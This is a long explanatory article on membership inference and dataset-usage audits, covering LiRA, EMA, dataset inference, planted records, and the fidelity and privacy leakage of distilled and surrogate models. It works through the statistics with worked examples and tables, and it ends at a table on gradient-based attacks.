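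$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the real model gives two patients' true diagnoses a probability of 0.97, so $\phi$ is 3.48 for both and a threshold on confidence would treat them alike. The first patient has typical symptoms. Shadow models average 3.8 if they trained on this patient and 3.2 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 0.99, so the score is no evidence either way. The second patient has a rare combination of symptoms, and shadow models average 3.5 if they trained on this patient and 0 if they didn't, with the same standard deviation. The ratio is about 420, which is strong evidence of membership.

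On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss rule identified none. Their average accuracies were 63.8% and 59.4%, so the older practice of scoring attacks by average accuracy had missed this difference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the "gold standard for high-precision inference".

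An auditor with only a prediction table can't run LiRA, because it uses the row's true label and needs labelled data of the same kind to train the shadow models. A version that needs less computation trains only shadow models that exclude the row. An auditor could try this version with the predicted class in place of the true one, since the two are usually the same for a memorised row, but would still have to find the labelled data and know roughly how the developer trained the model.

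### What recent tests found

LiRA has performed worse in later work than in its original evaluation. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested it with an attacker who did not know the training method, the data distribution or the share of members. LiRA identified only 0.17% of the CIFAR-10 members when no false positives were allowed.

Jebreel and Sánchez kept the attacker well informed but trained the target models with standard techniques against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA found fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on a much larger image collection reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose at each step, from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%, so developers have good commercial reasons to train models that leak less.

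Earlier tests had chosen the threshold using the target model's own results, which a real attacker doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez took the threshold from shadow models instead, the false-positive rate often differed from the intended rate. With members making up 1% of the population, an average of 67% of LiRA's membership claims were correct for the models with reduced overfitting, but the figure varied enormously from one model to the next. Raising someone's chance of being a member from 1% to 67% is poor proof, but it is still a large gain in information and would justify a closer look at that person's case.

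LiRA's results were also hard to reproduce. The researchers ran the whole procedure 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 images as members in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable, so LiRA seems better suited to finding the more exposed part of a data set than to identifying individual members.

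*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) applied a similar standard to 13 influential attacks, using 61 combinations of attack and data set from the original papers. If members made up 10% of the population, at least 95% of accusations would be correct in only 16 of these combinations. For one attack on CIFAR-100, the share of correct accusations fell from 98.7% with equal numbers of members and non-members to 89.0% with 10% members. No attack was both reliable and computationally practical against a competitive model without serious overfitting. The review concludes that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy under realistic conditions. Some of its requirements are debatable, since a wealthy attacker might pay to train 256 shadow models, but the drop in precision follows mathematically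 from the smaller share of members.

BlindMI was not among the 13. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, treat label-free attacks as a separate line of work and give BlindMI as their example. The fixed-set version of BlindMI had false-positive rates between 6% and 83% on its eight data sets, so it would fail the review's standard on all of them. Even on the birds data set, if 10% of the inputs were members and the error rates stayed the same, only about 66% of accusations would be correct.

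### Why language models are different

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Each token in a training text is therefore the outcome label for the text that precedes it, and anyone who has the text has the labels. If a table lists training texts with the probability the model gave to each actual token, an auditor can compute the loss exactly. A common summary is the perplexity,

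$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.93. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

Low perplexity suggests membership, but it can also result from repetition or stock phrases. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes two ways to account for this. One compares the perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. The other, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens, such as the one with a probability of 0.2 above, because a text the model has never seen is more likely to contain tokens to which the model gives a very low probability.

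Having the labels doesn't solve the comparison problem. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that attacks that ignore the difficulty of each text can't reliably tell an easy non-member from a hard member. Even LiRA found only 1.4% of the training sentences at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when Carlini and colleagues tried it on a small language model trained on the same text 20 times over. Larger models are usually trained on far more text with less repetition, and earlier studies that Jebreel and colleagues cite found that attacks on them barely beat guessing.

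The exception also applies only to predicting text. If a hospital adapts a language model to read a patient's notes and predict readmission within 30 days, the outcome label is whether the patient was readmitted in that time. The notes don't contain that label, so an auditor with only the notes and the predictions doesn't have it.

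## Data-removal audits: was this data set used?

An auditor who can't tell whether one row was in the training data may still be able to tell whether a whole list was. This question often comes up when people withdraw consent. Suppose 800 patients let a hospital train a model on their chest X-rays and later withdraw their permission. The hospital says it has removed the X-rays from the model, either by retraining without them or by "unlearning", which adjusts the finished model to cancel their influence. An auditor has to check that claim using the list and the model's predictions for it. The list and predictions together are nearly a prediction table, except that the rows aren't known to be training inputs.

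### How EMA tests a list

Huang, Li and Li (2021), in *EMA*, designed an audit for this situation with medical images in mind. The auditor has the model's probabilities for every row on the list and knows the algorithm that trained the model, but has neither the weights nor the training data. The auditor also needs a calibration set, which is labelled data of roughly the same kind. The procedure has four steps:

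1. Split the calibration set in two and train a model on one part, using the developer's algorithm.
2. For each of three signals, find the threshold that best separates the rows this calibration model trained on from the rows it didn't.
3. Apply the thresholds to the audited model's predictions for the list. A row counts as memorised if it passes at least one of them.
4. Write 1 for each memorised row and 0 for each of the others, and use a t-test to compare this column with a column of all ones.

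The three signals are whether the top class is correct, the probability of the true class, and the negative entropy. The test assumes that the model has memorised the list. If the p-value is 0.1 or less, the auditor concludes that the model has not memorised it.

Huang and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, trained on 10,000 images, and on one that looks for pneumonia, trained on 4,000 chest X-rays. They divided each training set into five lists and added two lists that the model had never seen:

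| List | Rows | EMA score |
|---|---|---|
| Digits used in training (five lists) | 2,000 each | 1.00 |
| Other digits from the same collection | 2,000 | 0.00 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 2,000 | 0.00 |
| X-rays used in training (five lists) | 800 each | 1.00 |
| Other X-rays from the same collection | 800 | 0.00 |
| Children's X-rays from another collection | 800 | 0.00 |

Every verdict was correct, even when the researchers corrupted up to half the calibration set by adding noise or, for the digits, rotating the images. An earlier method wrongly reported that the model had forgotten all five lists of X-rays it had trained on.

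### Three rows decide the verdict

These results look more decisive than they are, because of how the t-test works on a column of ones and zeros. If $u$ of the $n$ rows fail every threshold, the test statistic is

$$t=-\sqrt{\frac{u(n-1)}{n-u}}$$

which is close to $-\sqrt{u}$ for a long list. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how many rows fail, whatever the length of the list:

| Rows that fail every threshold | Score | Verdict |
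|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | memorised |
| 1 | 0.32 | memorised |
| 2 | 0.16 | memorised |
| 3 | 0.08 | not memorised |

Huang and colleagues report the same values for shorter lists. A score of 1.00 for 2,000 digits means that each digit passed at least one threshold. That is plausible for a network that classifies all its training images correctly, since a correct answer can be enough to pass.

An audit classifies unseen lists as "not memorised" because the model gets some new images wrong. Suppose the model is right about 95% of new images and correctness is the only signal. A list of 2,000 new images would then have about 100 errors, but a list of 20 would have about one, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised it. EMA made this mistake on short lists. It classified 50 unseen digits as memorised at all six levels of calibration quality, and did the same with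 every unseen list of five X-rays. A patient therefore can't rely on it to check a handful of their own scans.

Long lists create the opposite risk. A classifier that gets 99.9% of its training images right still gets ten wrong in a list of 10,000, which could be enough for a verdict of "not memorised" even when the developer has removed nothing. Partial removal is also a problem. If the hospital removed only 100 of 2,000 images, about five of those might be misclassified, and the whole list would pass as removed. Huang and colleagues' tests don't cover this case because their lists were all either fully used or fully unused.

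The score is a p-value, which is not the probability that the model has memorised the list, although they describe it that way. A score of 1.00 means the test found no evidence against its starting assumption.

Without outcome labels for the list, the auditor can compute only one of the three signals, entropy. The auditor can't substitute the model's predicted class for the true one, because every prediction would then count as correct and every list could be judged memorised. Huang and colleagues plotted the three signals separately and found that used and unused lists differed on them, though less for the X-ray model, which has only two classes, than for the digit model. The auditor would still need labels for the calibration set to train the calibration model.

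### Why a list can be tested when single rows cannot

EMA needs a test that identifies nearly every row that was used in training, but an auditor who compares the data set with known non-members can use a much weaker test.

Suppose a row test flags 6% of members and 5% of non-members. A flag says almost nothing about one person. If half the candidates are members, someone the test flags has a 55% chance of being one. But over a whole list, the extra flags add up:

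| Rows on the list | Flags expected if unused | Flags expected if used | Standard deviation if unused | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 6.9 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 600 | 21.8 | 4.6 |

About 9% of unused lists of 1,000 rows would get 60 or more flags by chance, so 60 flags is weak evidence. Fewer than one in 100,000 unused lists of 10,000 rows would get 600. In general, with $n$ rows, the gap is

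$$z=\frac{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of members and non-members that the row test flags. A list 100 times as long makes the gap ten times as large.

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) analyzes an extreme case in which a simple linear model trains on 50,000 rows, each with 100 useful features and 900 that are pure noise. The model's weights retain a faint trace of each row's noise, so on average the model puts the training rows slightly further on the correct side of its decision boundary. A guess about whether one row was in the training data is right about 53% of the time, but a test on the whole data set is wrong about once in $10^{26}$ tries. In experiments with image classifiers, 50 training images were enough for more than 99% confidence. Those tests measured each image's distance from the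 decision boundary, which requires query access to the model or its weights.

One of the two assumptions behind the table's arithmetic is that the rows are close to independent. If the 10,000 rows are ten scans each from 1,000 patients, and a patient's scans always get the same verdict, the auditor has only 1,000 independent observations and the gap falls back to 1.45.

The test also assumes that the 5% rate applies to this list, which requires a comparison set from the same source. If a difference between the two groups of patients raises the rate to 6% on an unused list, a longer list only makes the auditor more confident of the wrong answer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns of this error with blog posts, where a mismatched comparison set can make an unused list look used. The comparison set also has to be large. If it has 10,000 rows, like the list,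 chance variation in how many of its rows are flagged reduces the gap from 4.6 standard errors to about 3.1.

Current list tests follow this pattern. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes a typical test, which gives each recording a membership score and checks whether the average is higher on the suspect list than on recordings known to be outside the training data. The test reports use only if the p-value is below 0.01. Unlike EMA, it starts from the assumption that the developer did not train on the list.

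### What the model would have done without the data

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, argue that no such test can support an accusation against a large commercial model. An accuser has to show that the test rarely accuses innocent developers. Its false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

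where $D_0$ is the training data without the disputed data $x$, $T$ is the test's measurement, and $S$ is the set of results that lead to an accusation. The probability is over models trained without $x$. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train such models, which takes the rest of the training data, the developer's method and a great deal of money.

Researchers usually test one model on many other records instead, but the false-positive rate on those records can differ from the chance of a false accusation over the record in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a record on which any model trained without it has a loss of 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss during training. The loss on every other unseen record is always 1. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of use finds no false positives among the other records, but has a 50% chance of falsely accusing a developer who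 didn't use this one.

They go through three ways of choosing comparison records and reject each of them:

- **Records from after training ended.** These have the same problem as patients who arrive later. A newspaper's new articles, for example, mention new events.
- **Records from just before and just after the cut-off date.** These are more alike, but the test then covers only a narrow window. The developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the suspect records were used. Stated cut-off dates can also be wrong.
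- **Unpublished alternatives, such as drafts.** Final versions usually differ from drafts. Publication also changes the rest of the internet. If J.K. Rowling had picked "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne", a model that never saw the books would still find the published name more likely, because it had read reviews and fan pages.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, show how a developer accused of training on a data set could respond in court. Membership tests often flag records that were never used in training but closely resemble ones that were, so the developer could run the accuser's test on such unused records and show the judge the false alarms.

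The argument is weaker against audits of small models. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests when the investigator controls the training process and can train models with and without the data. Retraining a network on 4,000 X-rays takes little compute, so an auditor with the hospital's method and its other training images could train both versions. EMA's auditor doesn't have those images and relies on one calibration model trained on different ones. An auditor with only a prediction table can't train even a calibration model.

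Despite this argument, list tests still have some value as evidence. A regulator deciding whom to inspect can tolerate more false alarms than a court can. *idSCD* (2026), a list test that uses the model's weights, recommends treating its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

### Records planted beforehand

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. In the first, the data owner picks a random string from a large set, hides it in the data before publication, and later checks how the model ranks it against the strings that the owner could have picked. If the model never saw the string, its rank is pure luck. The chance that it comes in the top $k$ is at most

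$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings. If there were 1,000 and the planted one ranks in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. Nobody has to know how the developer trained the model. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

| Proof | Needed before training | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random planted record | The owner plants it and records how it was chosen | The model's outputs for the planted record and its alternatives |
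| Watermarked text | The owner slightly favours a secret random set of words | Text or probabilities from the model |
| Verbatim extraction | Nothing | Queries that make the model reproduce a long passage |

If nobody planted records before training, an auditor who arrives afterward can use only extraction. Extraction works on models that generate text or images, but a model that returns "pneumonia: 83%" cannot reproduce an X-ray. Even if the hospital did plant records, a table of training inputs includes the planted records but not the alternatives that could have been planted, so the auditor would need the developer to run the model on those too.

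Some owners may have made a suitable random choice without planning an audit. If a hospital chose 5,000 of its 10,000 patients at random and shared only their records, the other 5,000 are a fair comparison group because, apart from chance, the two halves differ only in whether their records were shared. An auditor could compare the model's predictions for the two halves years later, provided the hospital kept a record of the draw and the developer supplied the predictions.

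Several recent systems make the random choice part of their design. *RepoMark* (2025) has programmers publish one of several equivalent versions of their code, chosen at random, and then tests whether a model assigns the published version a higher probability than the others. *HoneyImage* (2025) plants altered images in private collections, including medical ones, and queries a suspect model with them.

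### Recent audits and the access they need

Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, combine planted marks with pooling. Their tool, MembershipTracker, is for ordinary people who want to know whether a company trained an image classifier on their photographs. In the main example each person contributes 25 of 25,000 training images. The tool blends random coloured stripes into each image and adds a little patterned noise, and the resulting oddity makes the model memorise the images more strongly. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, detection improved at each step:

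| Method | Members detected |
|---|---|
| Unmarked images, tested one at a time | 1.28% |
| Images with stripes, tested one at a time | 16.44% |
| Images with stripes and noise, tested one at a time | 57.8% |
| The same marked images, using each person's average loss over 25 | 100% |

The last step did not change the images or the model. Some non-members have a low loss by chance, but 25 non-members rarely all have a low loss.

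Detection stayed at 100% with no false positives on five data sets, and marking one person's images lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A developer could make detection less reliable by adding noise during training. At the strongest noise setting, detecting every member meant wrongly flagging 3.1% of non-members, but the noise also lowered the model's accuracy from 66% to 50%. To run the audit, a person has to mark the images before the developer collects them, query the model afterwards, know the labels to compute the loss, and have similarly marked images that the developer didn't use.

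Other audits estimate how much of a list the developer used. In the earlier example, a list with flags on 5.5% of its rows would be half members, since 5.5% is midway between 5% and 6%. The row test is so weak that even with 10,000 rows, this estimate has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?* (Tong, 2025) reports errors of less than 10 points, but its method needs shadow models and records known to be outside the training data.

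*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make a variation of each picture on the list, and treats the variations as non-members. Generated pictures carry faint artefacts that a test could mistake for signs of non-membership, so the researchers also pass the original pictures through part of the same generator to give them the same artefacts. With 1,000 pictures and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average error was about 6 percentage points. The audit took 42.5 minutes on one high-end chip, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single shadow model. The method needs query access to the model. The researchers didn't test lists with no members, so the results don't show how often the method would falsely indicate that a developer had used the pictures.

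The artefacts cast doubt on a more striking result in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which identified individual training tracks with up to 98.6% accuracy. The members in its test were tracks from music collections, and the non-members were tracks that another AI system had generated from descriptions of the members. A classifier could do well on this test by distinguishing recordings from generated music. Łapacz and colleagues found that their own errors grew when they compared untreated pictures with generated ones. The music audit also needs query access and shadow models with known training data.

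### Removed data and unused data

All of EMA's "not memorised" lists were data that the model had never trained on. That is also true of removed rows when a hospital retrains from scratch, but may not hold when it uses unlearning instead. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that unlearning pushes a model away from the removed rows, so that it behaves differently on them than on either members or ordinary non-members. A membership test that has only those two categories may classify the removed rows as non-members and indicate that removal succeeded while traces remain. Their alternative estimates how far the removed rows have moved from the members towards the non-members. It needs known examples of both, and features computed from the model.

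With the model's predictions from before the removal, the auditor could also check whether predictions changed more on the removed rows than on the others. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) bases its audit on this comparison. None of the eleven existing unlearning methods it tested met all four criteria: forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities, resisting membership inference and leaving evidence that an auditor could check. Its own method adds that evidence after unlearning and hides it from ordinary users, so the auditor needs special access from the developer.

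## Student models: what a surrogate copies and what it gives away

The removal audits used a model's predictions to learn about its data, whereas researchers fit a surrogate to those predictions to learn about the model itself. The Chicago and Maryland surrogates did not show whether a close match on a table's rows extends to people outside it. Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name "knowledge distillation", in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. They usually want a smaller or more accurate model rather than an explanation, but they fit it the same way.

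### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students on their teachers' score vectors alone, without outcome labels, as an auditor with a prediction table would have to. They then measured fidelity on new inputs in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which teacher and student put the same class first. The average KL divergence compares the whole score vectors:

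$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j t_{ij}\log\frac{t_{ij}}{s_{ij}}$$

Here $t_{ij}$ and $s_{ij}$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to class $j$ for input $i$. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly. If the teacher's scores for one applicant are (0.90, 0.10), a student with scores of (0.85, 0.15) has a divergence of 0.01 and a student with scores of (0.60, 0.40) has a divergence of 0.23, although both have the same top class as the teacher.

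For the easy task of recognizing handwritten digits, the teacher was a small network trained on 200 examples. Students of the same design, trained on its predictions for 60,000 digits and several hundred thousand other characters, matched the teacher on over 99% of new digits.

Matching the teacher was much harder on photographs in 100 classes. A student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of new photographs, even with 50,000 computer-generated images added to its training data. When the teacher was an average of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps on a larger image collection and on film reviews.

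Even these figures overstate how well the students copy their teachers. Two unrelated models that are right about 75% and 95% of cases must agree on at least 70% of them, because both are often right. So the researchers also measured how well each teacher agreed with a student of some other teacher, and these students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own did. A surrogate's fidelity is therefore weak evidence about a particular model without a comparison, as was the Maryland tree's 99.69%.

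*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) later found the same general pattern in classifiers for sprays of particles in physics experiments. Learning from a teacher reduced the divergence between student and teacher for all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. But a student with only a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher as a student trained without one. This is discouraging for readable surrogates, which usually have far fewer parameters, although a model of loan applicants may be much simpler than a model of particle jets.

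A surrogate's accuracy is not a reliable sign of its fidelity. On small data sets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students which matched their teachers more closely also gained more from the teaching, though none matched perfectly. But in language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between student-teacher agreement and student performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report what a student has lost, because it can keep its teacher's test score without keeping other behaviour.

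### Why the match breaks down

Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for why a student may not match its teacher. One is identifiability, meaning that many students can match the teacher on the available inputs but differ from it elsewhere. The other is optimisation, meaning that the training procedure fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the training inputs.

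The researchers concluded that optimisation was the main obstacle to matching the teacher. In one test, a student of the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the student's own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect match was possible, since the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. When the researchers started the student's weights a little over a third of the way from random values to the teacher's, agreement reached nearly 100%, but an auditor without the teacher's weights can't start a surrogate this way.

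For an auditor, though, this failure is less dangerous than an identifiability problem, because anyone with the table can count the rows on which the surrogate and the model disagree. An identifiability problem doesn't show up in that count. When the images were varied only by simple flips and crops, the students of the five-network teacher agreed with it almost perfectly on their training images, but on at most 84.5% of new ones.

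The researchers also tested how well students learn from a teacher's predictions on its own training data. They split the photographs in half, trained teachers on one half, and gave students the teachers' predictions for that half, the other half, or both. The training half corresponds to a prediction table, which lists a model's predictions on its training inputs. Students given the training half matched the teachers less closely on new photographs than students given the fresh half, but they classified the photographs more accurately. Students given both halves did best.

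Overfitting is a plausible reason. Suppose a two-class model is right about every row it trained on and about 75% of new cases. Its predictions in the table contain no mistakes, so a surrogate fitted to them can't learn where the model goes wrong. If the surrogate gets 80% of outcomes right, it will match the model on about 80% of the table rows that the auditor held out when fitting it. On new cases, if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 60% of the time and both wrong about 5%, so they will agree on only about 65% of cases. Holding out rows, as the journalists did in Maryland, can't reveal this drop, because the model trained on those rows too.

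### Between the rows and beyond them

Even a model with a single input can leave room for disagreement. Suppose a lender's table contains four incomes, and two candidate models each use one cut-off, $35,000 for model A and $55,000 for model B:

| Income | In the table? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | yes | refuse | refuse |
| $30,000 | yes | refuse | refuse |
| $40,000 | no | approve | refuse |
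| $50,000 | no | approve | refuse |
| $60,000 | yes | approve | approve |
| $70,000 | yes | approve | approve |

The models agree on every row of the table but disagree about everyone earning between $35,000 and $55,000. Any other cut-off between $30,000 and $60,000 would fit the table equally well. Decision-tree software would typically report the midpoint, $45,000, which looks much more precise than the evidence allows. If most of next year's applicants earn about $40,000, a surrogate with perfect fidelity on the table could still be wrong about most of them.

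An auditor with query access could submit an income of $40,000 and eliminate one of the models. But real models have many inputs, and queries chosen without knowing what real cases look like can produce a worse surrogate than a fixed table would. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a network that uses 23 facts about a credit card client in Taiwan to predict whether the client will default. The researchers queried the network with 10,000 made-up clients, drawing values from a mixture of standard distributions, and fitted a decision tree to its predictions.

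The tree matched the network on 82.7% of the made-up clients but only 25.3% of the real ones. Its first split checked whether a certain past payment was larger than 373,000, and it predicted "no default" for everyone above that amount. Only six of the 30,000 real clients were above it, and the tree predicted "default" for all but one of the rest. An auditor with only the made-up clients would have seen the 82.7% and had no reason to doubt the tree.

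More queries of the same kind didn't help. Across eight data sets, trees learned from made-up inputs had an average fidelity of 60% to 73%, depending on how the researchers drew the inputs. Their own method, which translates a network's weights directly into a tree, averaged 86%. It reached only 75.8% for the credit card network, where always predicting "no default" would have matched about 75% of the network's answers, since a tree that predicted default for almost everyone matched 25.3%.

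Training inputs are a better sample than these made-up clients because they show which input values real clients have. Only six clients had very large payments, however, so the inputs provide almost no information about such clients. The inputs also depend on how people were selected. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated 2,000 job seekers, with 23% of one gender group and 63% of the other applying. A model trained on the applicants therefore learned from an unrepresentative sample of the job seekers. Auditing it only on similar applicants does not show how it would treat the others if they began to apply.

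### Checking explanations that the provider supplies

Some providers supply explanations along with predictions. A local explanation covers one person and others like them, for example "the model approves nearly everyone with an income over $50,000 and no missed payments". Providers have an incentive to give flattering explanations, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked how much data an outsider would need to check them in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). Their auditor has a fixed random sample of cases, with the model's prediction and the provider's explanation for each, and can't choose new inputs.

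They treat an explanation for person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around that person and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ inside it. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

$$L(x)=\Pr\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\right]$$

The auditor chooses a limit $\gamma$, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations have an error above it. The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population inside the smallest region. Their auditing method needs a number of rows that grows no faster than roughly

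$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how much imprecision the auditor will accept in the limit and in the final estimate. They also proved that no method can do much better in general. For any auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations on which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless the number of rows is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$.

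The reason is that only rows inside a region can test the rule for that region:

| Share of people in the region | Expected rows in a table of 10,000 | Table needed to expect 100 rows in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1,000,000 |

In the last case, the one row probably belongs to the person the explanation is about, and any explanation can get that person's prediction right. The proof shows that an auditor cannot always solve this problem by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions, as the list tests do with rows. It constructs models for which a handful of rows from each region gives no information about how good the explanations are.

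The region an explanation covers can become tiny when there are many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data lying on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a ball-shaped region and a straight dividing line either has an error of at least one in six or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. That limit is about one person in 20,000 with 10 inputs and one in 69 trillion with 30.

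They built this example to be difficult, and many tables are easier. They expect auditors to be able to check rules like the one about income and missed payments when a table has few columns. A global surrogate is even easier to check. Its region is the whole population, so a few thousand randomly chosen rows are enough to measure its fidelity accurately. The result doesn't cover Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among the inputs, because they don't come with a region or a rule.

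Passing the check proves only that the explanations match the predictions. A rule about savings can fit every prediction of a model that uses only income, as in the example of the eight borrowers. A provider could also supply predictions that the deployed model did not make, so an auditor has to check separately where the table came from.

### What a student reveals about its teacher's data

Auditors often publish their surrogates, as the journalists did in Maryland. A surrogate consists of rules or curves and contains no rows, so publishing it might seem much safer than publishing the table. Developers have relied on a similar idea when they trained a student on a private model's predictions and released only the student.

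In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested how well distillation protects the teacher's training data. They trained teachers on private data and students on the teachers' predictions for different inputs, so no student saw a private row. They then attacked the students with a version of LiRA, a membership attack that uses shadow models, training a new teacher and student for each shadow model.

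The attack was less accurate on average against students than against teachers, but some private rows got almost no protection. For the least protected 5% of rows, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on photographs, less than 5 on shopping histories and less than 4 on hospital stays. Rows that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

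The information must have come through the teacher's predictions for other inputs. In one example, the researchers tried to tell whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only its predictions for ten other images it had not trained on. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

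Deleting a patient's row before publishing a table of predictions may not fully protect that patient, because the predictions in the remaining rows can still carry a trace of them. The trace is usually faint. On the photographs, this indirect attack found about 0.1% of members while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members, and it needed thousands of shadow models. Attacking the finished student worked better than attacking the predictions it had learned from. The student can't contain more information about the private rows than those predictions do, so training seems to gather the scattered traces into a form that is easier to detect.

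Language models have the same problem. In *Leaky Students* (2026), Lu, Patterson and colleagues studied student models that write text and learn from a teacher's guidance on it. The teacher uses private records to give that guidance. New text from the students revealed which records the teacher had used, even when the students' predictions for a fixed reference answer revealed little.

### Surrogates fitted to private rows

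A surrogate fitted to a prediction table is riskier than most of those students because it learns directly from the private rows. The closest experiment is Jagielski and colleagues' test of "self-distillation", in which teacher and student train on the same inputs. They varied how much the student learned from the teacher's predictions rather than the true labels. The attack was slightly more successful when the student relied more on the predictions, probably because it learned the teacher's memorised details a second time. Withholding the outcome labels from a surrogate therefore doesn't make it safe to publish.

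Their students were neural networks with plenty of room to memorise. Interpretable surrogates have less room, but some still leak information about the training data. Naretto and Monreale (2022), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers*, ran membership attacks on decision trees fitted to imitate other models and found that the trees increased the exposure of the training data. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, also tested rules that explain individual cases and attacks that need only predicted classes. They again concluded that adding explanations can put the privacy of people in the training data at risk.

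A surrogate can leak more than the model it imitates because it can itself overfit the rows. Suppose a hospital publishes a tree with a branch for women over 90 from one village, and only one patient fits that description. Anyone who knows her can work out that she was probably in the table and read off the model's prediction for her. Requiring at least 50 patients in every branch would prevent this, but the tree would follow the model less closely. The Maryland tree had only three questions, which left little room for such details.

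In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) note that global surrogates leak more as fidelity and overfitting increase. They also point out that a company can limit how many questions users ask an online service, or shut the service down, but can do neither with a surrogate that people have already downloaded.

### Explanations of single predictions

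Local explanations can also show who was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if each input changed slightly. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the rows it learns from, so small changes to those rows usually have little effect. The attack adds up how far each input's gradient $\phi_i$ is from the average gradient $\bar\phi$,

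$$\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar{\phi})^2$$

and classifies a person as a member if the total is low. It needs no outcome labels. Half the people in each test were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data set | Accuracy on training rows | Accuracy on new rows | Did the gradient attack work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | yes |
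| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 53% | no |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 97% | 29% | no |
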